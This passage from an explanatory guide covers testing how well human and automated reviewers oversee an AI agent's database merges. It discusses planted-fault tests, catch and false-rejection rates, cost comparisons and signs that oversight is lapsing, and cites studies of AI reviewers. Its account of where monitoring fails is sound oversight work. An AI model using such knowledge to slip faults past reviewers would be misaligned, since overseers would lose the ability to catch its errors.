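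The same distinction applies to automated reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see the evidence of the fault. When the evidence wasn't labelled by restaurant, adding a detailed account of how the assistant reached its recommendation lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. The models still caught nearly every fault, but they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. Chen and colleagues calculate that adding the account would be worthwhile only if a missed fault did about fifteen times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

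The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, and the estimates of *d′* are rough because the catch rates were close to 100%. The experiment included no people, so it doesn't show that a longer explanation would make the accounts colleague more suspicious. The results are still a reason for a firm to measure wrong rejections before it replaces him with a model.

Many tests leave these out, including the one with 1,053 testers, so nobody can calculate those testers' sensitivity. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both figures for experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1.

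### Comparing outcomes with and without the person

Even a sensitive reviewer may not be worth having if the review takes too long or a program could do it nearly as well. The firm needs to compare results with the reviewer, without the reviewer, and with an automated check instead. Vaccaro and colleagues found that most recent experiments on people and AI never tested the AI alone.

The table gives invented figures for the 600 merges, using reviewer A. It assumes that a wrong merge in the live database takes three hours to sort out and a wrongly stopped merge wastes five minutes.

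| | No check | Reviewer A | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong merges that get through | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| Right merges wrongly stopped | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| Reviewing time | None | 20 hours | Almost none |
| Delay to the mailing | None | Three days | None |
| Total cost in hours | 90 | 61 | 50 |

Having A check the merges is better than having no check, but the program takes less time overall, even counting the time spent fixing the wrong merges it misses. A stops three more wrong merges than the program does and spends 20 hours doing it, so he becomes the better choice once a wrong merge takes more than about 6 hours 40 minutes to fix. The total leaves out the three-day delay, which may not matter for a mailing next month but would matter a great deal for blocking a fraudulent payment.

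The program misses 15 faults, so the firm should also test the program and the person together to see how many of those he would catch.

For a fair comparison, the firm can run every arrangement on copies of the same merges and have two people who know the customers decide the correct answers afterward. If it compares different jobs instead, it should assign them to the arrangements at random. Otherwise people may send the harder jobs to human review, which would make the reviewer look worse than he is.

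Catching a fault doesn't always lead to a better outcome either. *EduPanel* reports that experts often recognised a wrong AI rating without changing their own. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the main US food-aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct only 80% of the real errors an AI system flags. It also counts the time they spend on false flags, a fifth of the total. If reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, checking the flagged cases alone would bring 17 jurisdictions within the target for payment errors, compared with 21 if they corrected them all. Adding ordinary review of other cases would raise those numbers to 24 and 27. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show why the firm should follow each rejected merge until someone has corrected it.

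A technology executive at the database company MongoDB makes a similar case for banks in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. He accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there. In that case, he argues, the bank should say that this is the checkpoint's purpose and not count it as protection against errors.

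### Running a test with planted faults

The firm doesn't know which real merges are wrong, so it can't calculate a catch rate from ordinary work. It can get one by adding merges it knows are wrong.

The catch rate depends largely on which errors are planted. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most of the AI systems that review scientific papers also caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. A firm that plants only absurd merges will therefore overestimate how well its oversight works. It should include the mistakes it fears, such as merged branches or a father and son combined into one customer, and report the catch rate for each kind.

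The planted errors should also include omissions, such as a correct merge removed from the list. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions.

The number of faults determines how precise the result is. Suppose the colleague catches 60% each time.

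| Planted faults | Caught | Plausible range for his true catch rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 | 18 | 41% to 77% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

These ranges assume that each fault is a separate test of his ability. If all 30 faults involve branches and he never looks at invoice addresses, he will miss all of them for the same reason, so the firm will learn only one thing about him.

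The faults should appear at unpredictable times, including late in a session and after a long run of correct merges, when attention is most likely to have fallen. They should also be rare. If only 3 of the 600 real merges are wrong, planting 30 faults makes wrong merges about ten times as common, and the colleague may start checking more carefully. The firm can instead plant one fault for every 100 real merges and collect 30 results over five jobs of this size.

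Planted faults don't show how often the colleague rejects sound merges. Someone else has to check his rejections to find that out. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods on an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers also checked 316 mistakes it had reported in real papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The firm can check the colleague's rejections in the same way, then estimate *F* by dividing the number of mistaken rejections by the number of sound merges he reviewed.

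Nobody should expect human reviewers to catch every error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises experiments on journal peer reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major planted errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

The test must not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The sales office can list the planted merges somewhere the colleague can't see and have software remove them before they reach the live database. If he reports a planted fault as an emergency, someone should tell him at once that it was planted, before he starts phoning customers. A hospital should plant faults only in training copies, because a false entry in a live record could hurt a patient even if someone meant to remove it an hour later.

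The firm should tell its reviewers that it runs such tests, why, and who sees the results, but not when a fault will appear. It shouldn't discipline anyone over a few results because, as the table shows, a reviewer who catches 6 faults out of 10 could be excellent or poor.

### How testing changes behaviour

People who expect a planted fault may search harder than usual, as some of the programmers with smart glasses may have done in their later tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar response in an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing figures from company accounts. The reviewer's instructions put a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours, so checking every draft saved time overall only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked more when it was told that errors were more common. This isn't direct evidence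 about people, but a person who thinks faults are common has the same reason to check more.

A single announced test will therefore probably overestimate the everyday catch rate. But if the firm tests continually and the colleague always knows that some merges may be planted, any extra attention becomes part of his normal work, and the measured rate applies for as long as the testing continues. The rate may fall again if the testing stops.

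### Signs that oversight is failing

Between tests, the firm can look for warning signs in its records:

- decisions that take less time than reading the request
- long periods with no rejections, questions or changes
- no difference between the time spent on easy and difficult cases
- rejections that nobody acts on.

To judge the first, the firm needs to know how long a careful reading takes. If a colleague who knows the customers needs at least 20 seconds to compare two records, a median decision time of four seconds is concerning. But the colleague may recognise some obvious pairs immediately, and there may be no rejections because the agent has done well. Neither sign proves that he has stopped paying attention, but each is a reason to plant some faults.

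A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for these records, both for people and for some automated reviewers. One model that Chen and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. A firm couldn't find that model's mistakes by looking for cases where its confidence was low.

### Rare and severe faults

The faults that matter most are often too rare to measure in ordinary work. Suppose one merge in 10,000 exposes a customer's confidential prices to a competitor. In ten jobs of 600 merges each, the firm has a 55% chance of seeing no such merge, with or without a reviewer.

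Comparing arrangements is even harder. If the colleague prevents half of these merges, the firm would need about 470,000 merges with him and as many without him to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is nearly 800 jobs of this size in each group. A comparison based on a few jobs will mostly reflect common, minor mistakes, and could lead the firm to remove a reviewer whose main value is preventing a disaster.

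Planted faults help because the firm can make a rare event happen as often as it likes. But catching 30 out of 30 is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence would require about 300 planted faults, all of them caught. Planted faults may also represent real ones poorly. Litvak raises this concern about his own 100 errors, and it is more serious for a kind of disaster that the firm has never seen.

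When a firm can foresee a severe fault, preventing it is usually easier than measuring how well people catch it. If the agent's login can't delete records, nobody needs to estimate how often the colleague would refuse a deletion. Where a person's judgement is needed, the firm can rehearse the whole response by planting a fault and timing how long it takes someone to stop the agent.
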